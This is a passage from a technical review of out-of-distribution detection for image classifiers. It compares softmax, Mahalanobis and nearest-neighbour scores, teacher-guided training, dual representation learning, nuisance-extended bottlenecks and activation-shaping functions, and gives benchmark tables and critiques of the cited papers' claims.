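| Out-of-domain set | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
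| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Places | 36.9 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| MNIST digits | 38.2 | 27.7 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Street numbers | 63.5 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72.4 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| Average | 53.0 | 12.5 | 13.2 |

All three scores come from the same network. They differ most on textures, where softmax confidence is no better than chance but the Mahalanobis distance detects most of the pictures. The features hold domain information that softmax confidence does not use.

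Fano's inequality converts a detector's error rate into a lower bound on the domain information in the features. At the threshold used for FPR@95, the Mahalanobis detector misses 5% of the out-of-domain images and rejects 12.5% of the in-domain ones. In an equal mix of the two, its error rate is 8.8%, so the features must hold at least 0.57 of the 1 bit needed to tell the groups apart. Softmax confidence has an error rate of 29%, which guarantees only 0.13 bits. Yang and colleagues cite the softmax result as a sign that the representation holds little domain information, but the Mahalanobis result on the same representation rules out that interpretation. Neither result directly measures the mutual information, as they acknowledge.

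They also argue that collapse affects closely related domains, citing ReAct's FPR@95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays. But softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 3.3% on the same images, so the failure comes from ReAct rather than the features.

Better evidence that training on labels harms detection comes from DINOv2, which Yang and colleagues scored in the same way before and after fine-tuning. With the nearest-neighbour score, fine-tuning raised the average out-of-domain FPR@95 from 0.9% to 25.4% but lowered the in-domain average from 79.7% to 61.9%. Training on labels from a single domain therefore made images from other domains harder to detect by distance, and unknown classes within the domain easier. Fine-tuning may have removed domain information or made class differences dominate the distances, but this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

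The contrastive network is weaker evidence because it started from random weights. The network detected out-of-distribution images less well than the fine-tuned ResNet-50, but its lack of pretraining may explain the difference.

### How far the domain filter helps

With nearest neighbours as the second detector, the filter lowered the out-of-domain error in all five splits of all eleven datasets, for all three networks. It hardly changed the in-domain error of the fine-tuned ResNet-50. This confirms that frozen DINOv2 features separate domains well. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because a second network that detects out-of-domain images well would help a weak detector regardless of why that detector is weak.

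The result is limited by the filter's dependence on clean training data. The rock dataset includes a photo of a kitchen with a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The filter then let through so many foreign pictures that the out-of-domain FPR@95 was still 52.5%. Setting the threshold at 98% of the training pictures instead of 99% cut this to 27.9%. The frozen features reached 6.6% on the same task without a fixed threshold, so they were not the cause of the high rate.

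Second, the gains with the Mahalanobis distance are puzzling. On colon tissue, ReAct alone had an FPR@95 of 61.2%, but the filter followed by ReAct had 0.7%. The filter must have caught nearly all the foreign pictures by itself, so combining it with any second detector should have given a rate near or below 1%. With the Mahalanobis distance, the rate was 6.9%. Adding the filter cut the Mahalanobis distance's error by a little under half on each of the eight sets, however easy or hard the set was. This suggests a fault in how the software combined the two scores, though Yang and colleagues do not comment on it.

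Third, they tuned the detectors' settings on validation images from Tiny-ImageNet, which is also one of the eight test sets. The chest X-rays help test a related concern, that DINOv2 recognises only the kinds of images it saw in pretraining. Yang and colleagues regard both colon tissue and X-rays as new to DINOv2, which separated them with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

### How many directions the features use

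If the features still contain domain information, the next step is to find where. Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how the features of a ResNet-50 spread out after ordinary training on eight of these datasets. For each direction in feature space, let λ̂ be its share of the total variance. The effective rank is

r = exp(−Σ λ̂ ln λ̂)

If four directions each have 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6.

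The table also gives the within-class share of the variance and the nearest-neighbour score's out-of-domain FPR@95. "Guided" refers to the group's teacher-guided training.

| Dataset | Training classes | Variance within classes | Rank, ordinary | Rank, guided | FPR@95, ordinary | FPR@95, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 0.9% | 5.2 | 12.1 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Food | 67 | 2.0% | 65.3 | 117.1 | 62.8% | 50.5% |
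| Clothing | 7 | 2.8% | 6.2 | 18.0 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 6.5% | 8.1 | 15.9 | 31.4% | 4.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 7.2% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 31.5% | 17.9% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 65.1% | 4.5 | 47.0 | 33.9% | 28.3% |
| Waste | 6 | 77.2% | 79.0 | 64.9 | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 89.5% | 307.9 | 389.3 | 60.4% | 40.4% |

Only the waste and rock datasets avoid severe collapse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the variety within each class. Pictures of marble, for example, differ so much from one another that the network can't merge them without losing cues it needs to recognise marble.

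The amount of training is another possible cause. The three datasets with the most variance within classes are also the three smallest. The rock classifier trained on 1,245 pictures in batches of 256 for 300 passes, or about 1,500 steps, compared with about 55,000 for the colon tissue classifier. Classes tend to contract towards single points late in training, so training on the smaller datasets may have ended before their classes had contracted as far.

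OOD features usually have a larger component outside the class subspace than in-distribution features do. This is consistent with the good results of the Mahalanobis distance, which is sensitive to those directions. But we can't tell from a higher average how much the two groups overlap.

Effective rank alone is a poor predictor of detection. If low rank were the main cause of poor detection, waste and rocks should be the easiest datasets, but the rock classifier had the second-highest error and the severely collapsed colon classifier had the lowest. This doesn't rule out an effect of rank, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including accuracy.

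### Teacher-guided training

The domain filter needs a second network at test time. Teacher-guided training uses the second network only during training, as a teacher for the classifier:

1. Pass each training picture x through a frozen DINOv2 to obtain the teacher's features u(x).
2. Compute the average features μ_c of each class and the overall average μ.
3. Subtract μ from u(x), then remove the directions that separate the class averages. With P as the projection onto those directions, this leaves the residual u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ).
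4. Attach a small extra network h to the classifier's features z and train it to predict the residual while the classifier learns the labels.
5. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

The loss is

L = classification loss + λ(1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x)))

where the cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors and λ was 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose the teacher's features have two dimensions and the averages of two equally common classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A picture with features (1.2, 0.5) has the residual (0, 0.5). The residual leaves out the first coordinate, which separates the classes, and the classifier has to preserve enough information to recover the second.

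Subtracting the overall average also removes whatever all the training pictures share, such as being X-rays. This loses no training signal, because the extra network could predict a constant without using the picture. The classifier therefore learns how pictures vary within the domain rather than what defines it. Detection improves only if the features that track this variation also respond to pictures from outside the domain.

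For the ResNet-50, the published averages over eight datasets are as follows (FPR@95, in per cent):

| Score | Out-of-domain, ordinary | Out-of-domain, guided | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |
| Energy | 52.7 | 41.7 | 73.9 | 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |

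The headline Mahalanobis gain of 11.6 points doesn't match the results for the individual datasets, which average 22.5% for ordinary training and 15.6% for guided training, a gain of 6.9 points. In-domain, the average falls from 68.4% to 63.2%, which is 5.2 points rather than the reported 11.1. Domain Bench supports the 22.5% average for ordinary training, since its Mahalanobis results for the same eight datasets average 22.9%. The nearest-neighbour averages do match the individual results, so the 12.3-point out-of-domain gain for that score is more dependable.

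The benefit varied widely between datasets and scores. On colon tissue, the Mahalanobis distance improved from 12.7% to 0.7%. On clothing, softmax confidence worsened from 19.7% to 53.7%, although both distance scores improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the variance over more directions can blur class boundaries that were already well placed. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, fell by 4.1 on yoga poses and barely changed on most of the others.

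They also report that detection improves in proportion to the gain in effective rank, and illustrate this with five datasets. The nearest-neighbour results for all eight datasets do not follow that pattern. On yoga poses, rank rose by 42 and FPR@95 improved by 5.6 points, while on satellite images rank rose by only 8 and FPR@95 improved by 26.7 points. On the waste dataset, detection improved slightly even though the listed rank fell.

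The gain may therefore have a simpler explanation. The teacher has seen far more varied pictures than the student, so copying any part of its features might help. The rise in accuracy on rocks and food also suggests this, because restoring only domain features would not obviously improve classification. The published ablations vary λ but not the target. Training a student on the teacher's complete features would show whether removing the class directions matters.

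When the student was itself a DINOv2, the distance scores barely improved out-of-domain, with Mahalanobis going from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student having little to learn from a teacher with the same architecture and pretraining. But softmax confidence and energy still improved by 8 to 9 points, so this explanation accounts for only some of the scores.

The results for the teacher alone also depend heavily on the score. With the Mahalanobis distance, frozen DINOv2 features had an average FPR@95 of 1.1% out-of-domain and 81.2% in-domain. On held-out types of colon tissue, the FPR@95 was 100%, but the AUROC was 28.6%, far below chance, because the score usually ranked the unknown types as more familiar than the known ones. The features must therefore contain some information about tissue type, although Yang and colleagues conclude from the FPR@95 that they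 contain none. In Domain Bench, the nearest-neighbour score on frozen DINOv2 features reached an AUROC of 73.0% on the same task.

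## Training methods that recover discarded information

The improvement from teacher-guided training may have come from the restored features or simply from copying a better network. Other methods for recovering discarded information have the same problem, because each also adds something, such as a second network, a decoder or extra training, that can improve detection without recovering anything. A fair test therefore needs a comparison network with the same additions but no recovery step. Ideally, it would also show that the information was missing before the recovery step and present after it, for instance by training a small classifier on the features.

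### A second network for missed cues

In *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhao and Cao (2022) argue that a classifier relies on the part of an image most strongly related to the label and neglects parts more weakly related to it. In their example, a network that recognises dogs by the head alone will confidently label a bag a dog if part of the bag resembles a dog's head. A second network that used the body would give a different prediction.

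To show that such a second source of information exists, they apply the chain rule to the image X, its label Y and the first network's representation D:

I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(X;Y|D)

The last term is the label information that D has missed. Zhao and Cao note that it cannot be negative and conclude that D is insufficient. But the term can be zero, and it is zero whenever D is sufficient. They then assume that a second representation C holds exactly the missing part, so that I(C;Y) = I(X;Y|D) and

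I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(C;Y)

If D is sufficient, this equation leaves C with no information about the label at all.

The dog example does not satisfy the equation either. Suppose half the pictures show dogs, and either the head or the body is enough to recognise one. The head and the body then each hold 1 bit about the label, so the equation would require the picture to hold 2 bits about a label whose entropy is only 1 bit. The equation describes two sources that each supply information the other lacks, but the head and the body supply the same information about the label.

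Zhao and Cao also want C and D to share as little information as possible. But two representations that both predict the label must overlap:

I(D;C) ≥ I(D;Y) + I(C;Y) − H(Y)

If two networks each classify 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, Fano's inequality guarantees that each representation holds at least 2.88 of the 3.32 bits of label information. The two representations therefore share at least 2.43 bits.

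Redundancy is a better justification for the method. In the training data, the body may add no information about the label beyond what the head provides, but an unfamiliar picture can match one cue without the other. If the first network gives "dog" 98% and the second gives it 10%, averaging them lowers the confidence to 54%. This reasoning applies to any two networks that rely on different cues, including those in an ordinary ensemble, even if the first network missed no label information.

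Dual Representation Learning (DRL) trains the second network to differ from the first:

1. Train a network on the labels and freeze it. Its output for an image is a vector of logits, d.
2. Estimate the covariance Σ of these vectors over the training images.
3. Train an auxiliary network with output μ so that the shifted logits c = μ − ε(Σd + (μ·d)μ) predict the label. The main experiments use ε = 0.001.
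4. For a new image, average the softmax probabilities from c and d, and use the largest average as the OOD score.

The shift is meant to make c differ from d, but it is weak. Suppose the auxiliary network is an exact copy of the first, and both give the correct class a logit of 10 and the other nine classes a logit of 0. With balanced classes, each logit has a variance of 9 and each pair of logits has a covariance of −1. The shift changes the logits to 8.91 and 0.01, which lowers the confidence only from 99.96% to 99.88%. A copy would still have a very low training loss, so nothing forces the auxiliary network to use the body.

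### Whether DRL is more than an ensemble

Zhao and Cao tested DRL with ResNet-18 networks on eight OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, DRL's average AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 78.7% for the first network's softmax confidence and 79.9% for the best of the other post-hoc scores, a Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers. With Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the gain over softmax confidence was smaller, from 75.2% to 76.9%. DRL's FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 was 65.0%, worse than the 62.1% for a single network that also learned to recognise how far each training picture had been rotated.

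Three of the eight OOD sets contain birds, dogs, or cats and dogs, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. A confident answer is often correct on those pictures, so a low AUROC on these sets is not a failure. On the other five sets, the average AUROC rose from 87.6% to 90.1%.

The most important control sets ε to zero, which removes the shift and leaves an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Zhao and Cao found that detection gradually improved as ε increased from zero, so the shift improves detection beyond what ensembling alone achieves. They also trained larger ordinary ensembles, and one with five networks came close to DRL.

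Other results suggest that much of the benefit comes from averaging. The auxiliary network alone detected OOD inputs only slightly better than the first network. Both networks were overconfident, but their average was almost perfectly calibrated. When Zhao and Cao replaced Σ with an identity matrix or random numbers, the average AUROC stayed between 80.7% and 81.9%.

The AUROC also rose with the capacity of the auxiliary network, from 80.0% with a very small one (two hidden layers of 128 units) to 82.7% with a large DenseNet.

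As evidence that the networks use different cues, Zhao and Cao show heat maps of the image regions that influence each one. On a picture of a malamute, the first network responds mainly to the head and the second to the body. But two independently trained networks may also respond to different regions, and Zhao and Cao show no heat maps for such a pair.

### Features that all the classes share

A network may also ignore features because every class has them. *Model2Detector* (Sontakke, Ramanan et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. The shape and colour of the eyes help tell the two apart, but fur and tails don't, so training discards them. Yet the lack of fur and a tail would show that a car is neither a cat nor a dog.

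Their method takes a trained classifier and retrains a copy of it very briefly:

1. Replace the copy's classification layer with an untrained decoder.
2. Train the copy and the decoder for a handful of gradient steps, typically ten, to reconstruct the input image.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each class's features in the retrained copy, with one covariance for all classes.
4. Score a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class centre, while the original network continues to classify it.

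Sontakke and colleagues assume that some OOD data is available to train the detector, which makes the task easier than detecting entirely unknown inputs.

Like teacher-guided training, however, reconstruction requires the code to record only what varies between training pictures. If every picture has fur, the decoder can reproduce the fur without any information from the code.

One of their comparisons isolates the reconstruction steps well, because the network, the layer and the score all stay the same. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

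| Training data and OOD data | No reconstruction | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, street numbers | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100, street numbers | 59.9 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 62.2 |
| Average of seven other pairs | 91.7 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 88.6 |
| Average of all nine pairs | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.7 | 83.8 |

Ten steps of reconstruction improved detection by 1.4 points on average, with nearly all of the gain on street numbers. After 100 steps, detection was worse on average than before reconstruction. If the gain came only from recovered information, longer reconstruction should not have reversed it. The longer reconstruction may have broken up the class clusters that the Mahalanobis distance depends on. Ten more steps of ordinary classification training would be a further control, but Sontakke and colleagues did not report it.

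Their main results come from a version that combines four layers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and street numbers as the unfamiliar images, it reached an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence and 96.7% for ODIN. On reduced ImageNet photographs it reached 98.4%, compared with 91.0% for softmax confidence and 94.0% for ODIN. But using four layers instead of one raised the AUROC on street numbers by 20.7 points, over four times the gain from ten steps of reconstruction. Without results for the same four layers before reconstruction, most of the improvement cannot be attributed to recovered features.

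Sontakke and colleagues tested whether the pretrained classifier mattered by giving an untrained autoencoder the same ten steps. It reached only 55.6% on street numbers, so the classifier's features were essential there. But it reached 90.2% on the reduced ImageNet photographs, almost as high as the trained classifier's softmax confidence. Those photographs must differ from CIFAR-10 in simple ways that a barely trained network can detect, so success on them is little evidence about features like fur and tails.

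### A separate code for everything else

*Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses reconstruction throughout training rather than for only ten steps. Its network has two codes. The code z predicts the label, and the nuisance code z_n stores whatever else is needed to reconstruct the picture but should contain nothing about the label. If the two codes together must preserve the whole picture, every cue to the label has to go into z, including the dog's body as well as its head.

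The nuisance-extended information bottleneck (NIB) maximises

I(z;y) − β I(x;z) − I(z_n;y) + α I(x;z,z_n)

where x is the picture and y its label. The first two terms are the usual bottleneck. The third removes label information from the nuisance code, and the fourth rewards the two codes for preserving the picture.

The trainable version adds a decoder for reconstruction to VIB. An additional classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, while the encoder learns to make those predictions uninformative. A discriminator pushes the two codes towards independent standard Gaussians. In convolutional networks, Jeong and colleagues compute both codes from the means and variances of feature maps at several depths, because the last layers often lack the fine detail needed for reconstruction.

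A lemma about corrupted pictures supports the design. Its assumptions are that the corruption preserves the information about the label, that the corrupted picture's two codes completely determine that picture, that its nuisance code is independent of the label, and that the two codes are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, z holds all the label information.

The lemma is false as stated. Let z and z_n be two independent fair bits, and let the label record whether they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, so all the conditions are met, but z contains none of the label's 1 bit of information. The conclusion does follow if z_n is independent of z and the label taken together.

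In practice, the classification loss makes z predict the training labels anyway. A more important gap is that the lemma's conditions must hold for the codes of corrupted pictures, but training enforces them only on training pictures. The lemma also doesn't cover unknown classes, because it assumes the label still applies.

### Corrupted pictures and unknown ones

NIB improved accuracy on corrupted images. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the average error over 15 kinds of corruption was 16.0% for ordinary training, 15.2% for VIB and 12.3% for NIB. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding errors were 41.3%, 42.2% and 35.8%.

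Augmentation does not account for this gain. PixMix, an augmentation method that mixes training images with pictures of patterns and fractals, had an error of 10.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Adding NIB reduced the error to 8.1%.

In the supplement, Jeong and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The errors, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
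|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 26.1 |
| VIB | 5.5 | 25.4 |
| NIB, β = 0.0001 | 7.1 | 23.3 |
| NIB, β = 0.01 | 7.4 | 26.3 |
| NIB without the loss that removes label information from z_n | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| NIB without the independence loss | 7.3 | 22.4 |
| NIB without the reconstruction loss | 8.3 | 29.2 |

Without reconstruction, the network did worse on corrupted images than an ordinary network. Removing the loss that keeps label information out of the nuisance code raised the error by only 0.8 points, and that version still beat ordinary training by 2 points. Removing the independence loss helped. The robustness therefore seems to depend more on learning to reconstruct than on cleanly separating the two codes. Stronger compression removed the benefit, which is consistent with the claim that the classifier needs more of the input.

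For detection, Jeong and colleagues used three scores. The first is softmax confidence. The second, the Dirichlet score, is −0.95 Σ ln p_k up to a constant, so it also takes into account how close the other classes' probabilities are to zero. The third adds −½‖z_n‖², the log density of the nuisance code under a standard Gaussian, again up to a constant. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

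| Training and score | Street numbers | LSUN scenes | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 94 | 94 | 92 | 86 | 64 |
| VIB, confidence | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 76 |
| NIB, confidence | 88 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 81 |
| VIB, Dirichlet | 97 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 78 |
| NIB, Dirichlet | 90 | 95 | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| NIB, Dirichlet and nuisance code | 98 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 79 |

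Softmax confidence became a worse detector on four of the five sets, which suggests that the additional cues in z did not make unfamiliar objects easier to recognise. NIB's near-perfect results on the first three sets came from adding the nuisance code to the score. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, adding the code did not improve detection, and VIB remained 2 points ahead.

Jeong and colleagues also report a gain on OBJECTS, a benchmark that counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a set of ImageNet photographs as in-distribution. The average AUROC rose from 78.4% for the best earlier method to 87.2%. The Dirichlet score accounts for part of this gain, since VIB with that score averaged 79.9%. NIB with the same score reached 82.4%, and the nuisance code added the remaining 4.8 points, mainly by raising the AUROC on texture images from 75.0% to 88.9%.

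The nuisance code acts as a density model of image details, much like the models that IB-INN and DAB add to a bottleneck. The ablation covers classification errors and image quality but not detection. One could test whether joint training matters by placing a separately trained autoencoder beside an ordinary classifier and adding the autoencoder's density score, but Jeong and colleagues report no such comparison.

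### Information about inputs that training lacks

None of these methods directly targets information about OOD inputs. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to do so with OOD Entropy Regularization (OER) in *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They start from the propositions that training a network to classify ID data can make it overconfident on the known classes and can compress information relevant to detection.

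OER addresses both problems by tuning a temperature coefficient to lower the network's confidence and by increasing the mutual information between the features and potential OOD inputs. Hu and colleagues report that this improves detection without reducing classification accuracy, and they include an ablation of the regularisation losses.

This kind of ablation can show that each loss helps, but not that it helps by restoring information. For the first remedy, the natural control is an ordinary network with a higher temperature at test time. Raising the temperature alone improved detection in the 2018 experiment by Alemi and colleagues.

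The second remedy needs either an assumption about OOD inputs or examples that stand in for them, because the ID-or-OOD variable is constant on the training data. If the method uses such examples, they may help even without the information term. Training on the same examples with a simpler loss, such as one that rewards low confidence on them, could test this.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026) raises a related objection, that an earlier approach computed mutual information for ID images and then extended it to OOD images, where the function is not defined. Its method uses both ID and OOD data with an additional artificial label, and replaces the KL divergence with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In its ablations, total variation gave better detection than the KL divergence.

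### When the more compressed layer detects better

The recovery methods are based on the assumption that features with more information improve detection. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tested diverse features and tightly clustered features in the same networks. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and split each into an encoder and a two-layer projector. In the encoder, a regulariser pushed neighbouring features apart to keep them diverse. The projector had fixed weights designed to draw the features of each class together, an effect known as neural collapse.

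For each part, they measured FPR@95 on eight OOD datasets with the energy score. They also trained a small classifier on the features to recognise the OOD datasets' own classes. Its error shows how much accessible information the features hold about unfamiliar objects. All values are in per cent, and lower is better:

| Network | Error on unfamiliar classes, encoder | Error on unfamiliar classes, projector | FPR@95, encoder | FPR@95, projector |
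|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 41.9 | 66.4 | 87.6 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 47.7 | 63.1 | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| Small vision transformer | 52.6 | 63.5 | 90.9 | 83.2 |

The projector computes its features from the encoder's, so it cannot hold information that the encoder lacks. The small classifiers show that much of the detail about unfamiliar classes is harder to read from the projector's features or is gone. Detection still improves because the energy score works better on the projector's tighter clusters. Recovering information therefore helps detection only if the score can use it.

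Preserving information earlier in the network helped slightly. In two otherwise identical VGG17 networks, the encoder's regulariser lowered the projector's FPR@95 from 67.5% to 65.1%. Fixing the projector's weights instead of training them lowered FPR@95 more, from 74.0% to 65.1%.

Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion. They measure collapse with NC1, which falls as features concentrate around their class averages. A two-layer projector was slightly less collapsed than a one-layer version (NC1 of 0.393 versus 0.375) but detected out-of-distribution inputs better, with an FPR@95 of 65.1% versus 87.4%. On the vision transformer, their method improved detection even though NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75.

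The ordinary networks in this study had FPR@95 values between 90% and 97%, close to the 95% expected from random scores, so the full method was compared with a weak baseline. ImageNet classes come from many domains, so the experiment does not test whether specialised classifiers lose domain features.

### Whether the information had left the network

Before retraining a classifier to recover discarded information, one can check whether an earlier layer still holds it. *EOOD* (2025) leaves the trained network unchanged and uses the conditional entropy of one block of layers as the OOD score. It chooses the block with the largest ratio of conditional entropy between ID inputs and artificial OOD inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues (2024) point out that most post-hoc scores cannot use information lost during feature extraction. Their method, described in *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling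 for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods*, uses the activations of intermediate layers to set a separate temperature for each input.

If such a score performs as well as a retrained network, the information was already available without retraining. Zhao and Cao's experiments partly test this by including the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance. DRL beat it by 2 points on CIFAR-10, but not on every OOD set.

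The successful methods may also share something besides recovered information. *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that networks trained with current detection methods encode more complex interactions between input variables than ordinary networks do. It tests whether this complexity explains the methods' success by forcing a network to learn interactions of a chosen complexity. A network that required a dog's head and body to appear together would fit both this explanation and Zhao and Cao's.

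Recent benchmark comparisons don't show which recovery method works best. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) uses the OpenOOD protocols on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but compares only cross-entropy, prototype, triplet and average-precision losses.

DRL and NIB can be roughly compared because Zhao and Cao, who tested DRL, and Jeong and colleagues, who tested NIB, both trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data. With softmax confidence, their ordinary networks had similar AUROCs of 87.0% and 86%, respectively. DRL raised AUROC by 2.5 points to 89.5%, while NIB with its full score stayed at 86%. In experiments by Apostolopoulou and colleagues on the same pair of datasets, an ordinary ensemble of five networks gained 2.4 points over a single network.

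## Bottlenecks that target detection instead of the class label

The recovery methods keep the class label as the training target and add a second representation or loss to save what that target would discard. A more direct approach is to change the target. Let D record whether an input is ID or OOD. A detection bottleneck looks for the code that maximises

I(Z;D) − β I(Z;X)

It keeps what separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones and can discard everything else, including the differences between classes.

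Suppose that half of all inputs are now green circles and squares, and the rest come from the toy dataset of red and blue circles and squares labelled by shape. A class bottleneck still keeps only the shape, which is 1 bit. A detection bottleneck keeps only whether the picture is green, which is also 1 bit. It discards the shape and the difference between red and blue, so neither code is useful for the other's task.

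The best detection code also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector is meant to catch. If they were red and blue triangles, the best code would record whether the shape is a triangle. The code designed for green shapes would treat every triangle as familiar, and a detector using it would have an AUROC of 50%. A training set without OOD inputs can't show which code is best, because D is constant on it. Hu and colleagues say this is why researchers usually train on the class label instead.

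### A loss for detection features

Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get around this by assuming a distribution for the OOD inputs. They start from a trained classifier and a feature Z from one of its layers, usually the last hidden one. From Z they derive a new random feature Z̃ for the detector, by minimising

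L = −KL(p(z̃|OOD)‖p(z̃|ID)) − KL(p(z̃|ID)‖p(z̃|OOD)) + β [I(Z;Z̃) − γ I(Z̃;D)]

The two divergences reward a feature whose ID and OOD values have very different distributions. The bracketed expression is the older form of the information bottleneck with D in place of the class label. β is the compression strength and γ is the weight on information about D. The paper calls these α and β, respectively.

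A one-dimensional case shows why the loss needs the bottleneck. Suppose Z is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for both groups, their means differ by Δ, and Z̃ = WZ + b plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Then

sum of the two divergences = W²Δ² / (s² + W²σ²)

I(Z;Z̃) = ½ ln(1 + W²σ²/s²)

As W grows, the divergences level off at Δ²/σ², while I(Z;Z̃) keeps growing. With Δ, σ and s all equal to 1, β = 0.5 and the γ term left out, the values in nats are:

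| W | Divergences | I(Z;Z̃) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.15 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.16 |

The best W is about 1.73. Without the bottleneck, a larger W would always be slightly better. If β is 2 or more, the best W is 0 and the feature carries no information.

This case shows that the loss can have a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show that the new feature improves detection. Multiplying a single feature by a positive number leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, and adding noise can only make the ranking worse. Improving detection requires applying a nonlinear function to many features before a score combines them.

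### From assumed distributions to shaping functions

Several post-hoc detectors already apply such functions to each activation in the last hidden layer and then compute the energy score. ReAct caps large activations, and FS-OPT uses a function that slopes downwards at large values. VRA sets small activations to zero and caps large ones, while ASH removes small ones and may rescale the rest.

Mondal and colleagues treat activations as independent and use the same function for all of them. They assume that ID activations are Gaussian, choose a distribution for OOD activations, and find the mean and spread of Z̃ for each activation by gradient descent. The optimal spread was never zero in their simulations, but the detector they tested uses only the mean. The resulting curves resemble the existing functions:

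| Assumed OOD activations | Compression | Small activations | Large activations | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Weak | Kept | Curve slopes down | FS-OPT |
| Gaussian | Strong | Kept | Curve goes flat | ReAct |
| Laplace or inverse Gaussian | Strong | Set to zero | Curve goes flat | VRA and ASH |

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it produces extreme values more often. The inverse Gaussian, applied to the distance from the ID mean, puts most of its probability where ID activations are rare.

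The curves are similar, but this does not prove that ReAct or ASH minimises this loss. Mondal and colleagues say only that these methods may make such assumptions implicitly.

The distribution assumed for OOD activations can change whether a given activation indicates an ID or an OOD input. Suppose ID activations follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.66. If OOD activations follow the same Gaussian shifted up by 1, an activation of −2 is about 310 times more likely to come from an ID input. If they follow a Laplace distribution centred at 0 with scale 1, the same activation is about 11 times more likely to come from an OOD input.

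### The new function on benchmarks

Because the true OOD distribution is unknown, Mondal and colleagues propose a piecewise linear function with seven parameters that can approximate all these curves. They choose the parameters by minimising FPR@95 on validation data. For ImageNet classifiers, the OOD validation data are images of Gaussian noise.

These are averages over eight OOD datasets, with FPR@95 first and AUROC second, in per cent:

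| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 69.3 / 76.3 | 69.8 / 77.4 |
| Energy, no shaping | 61.0 / 81.0 | 74.0 / 67.7 |
| ReAct | 42.3 / 86.5 | 73.8 / 76.9 |
| VRA | 38.0 / 88.6 | 98.4 / 35.7 |
| FS-OPT | 39.8 / 88.6 | 69.5 / 82.7 |
| New function | 35.8 / 89.4 | 67.7 / 81.1 |
| ASH-S | 34.7 / 90.3 | 99.5 / 18.5 |

The new function is more consistent across architectures than VRA and ASH, which fail badly on the transformer. Among methods that shape each activation separately, it had the lowest FPR@95 in all eight combinations of network and training data, but the highest AUROC in only four. With a small MLP-Mixer, its AUROC was lower than the unshaped energy score's on both CIFAR-10 (81.7% against 82.8%) and CIFAR-100 (73.5% against 75.3%).

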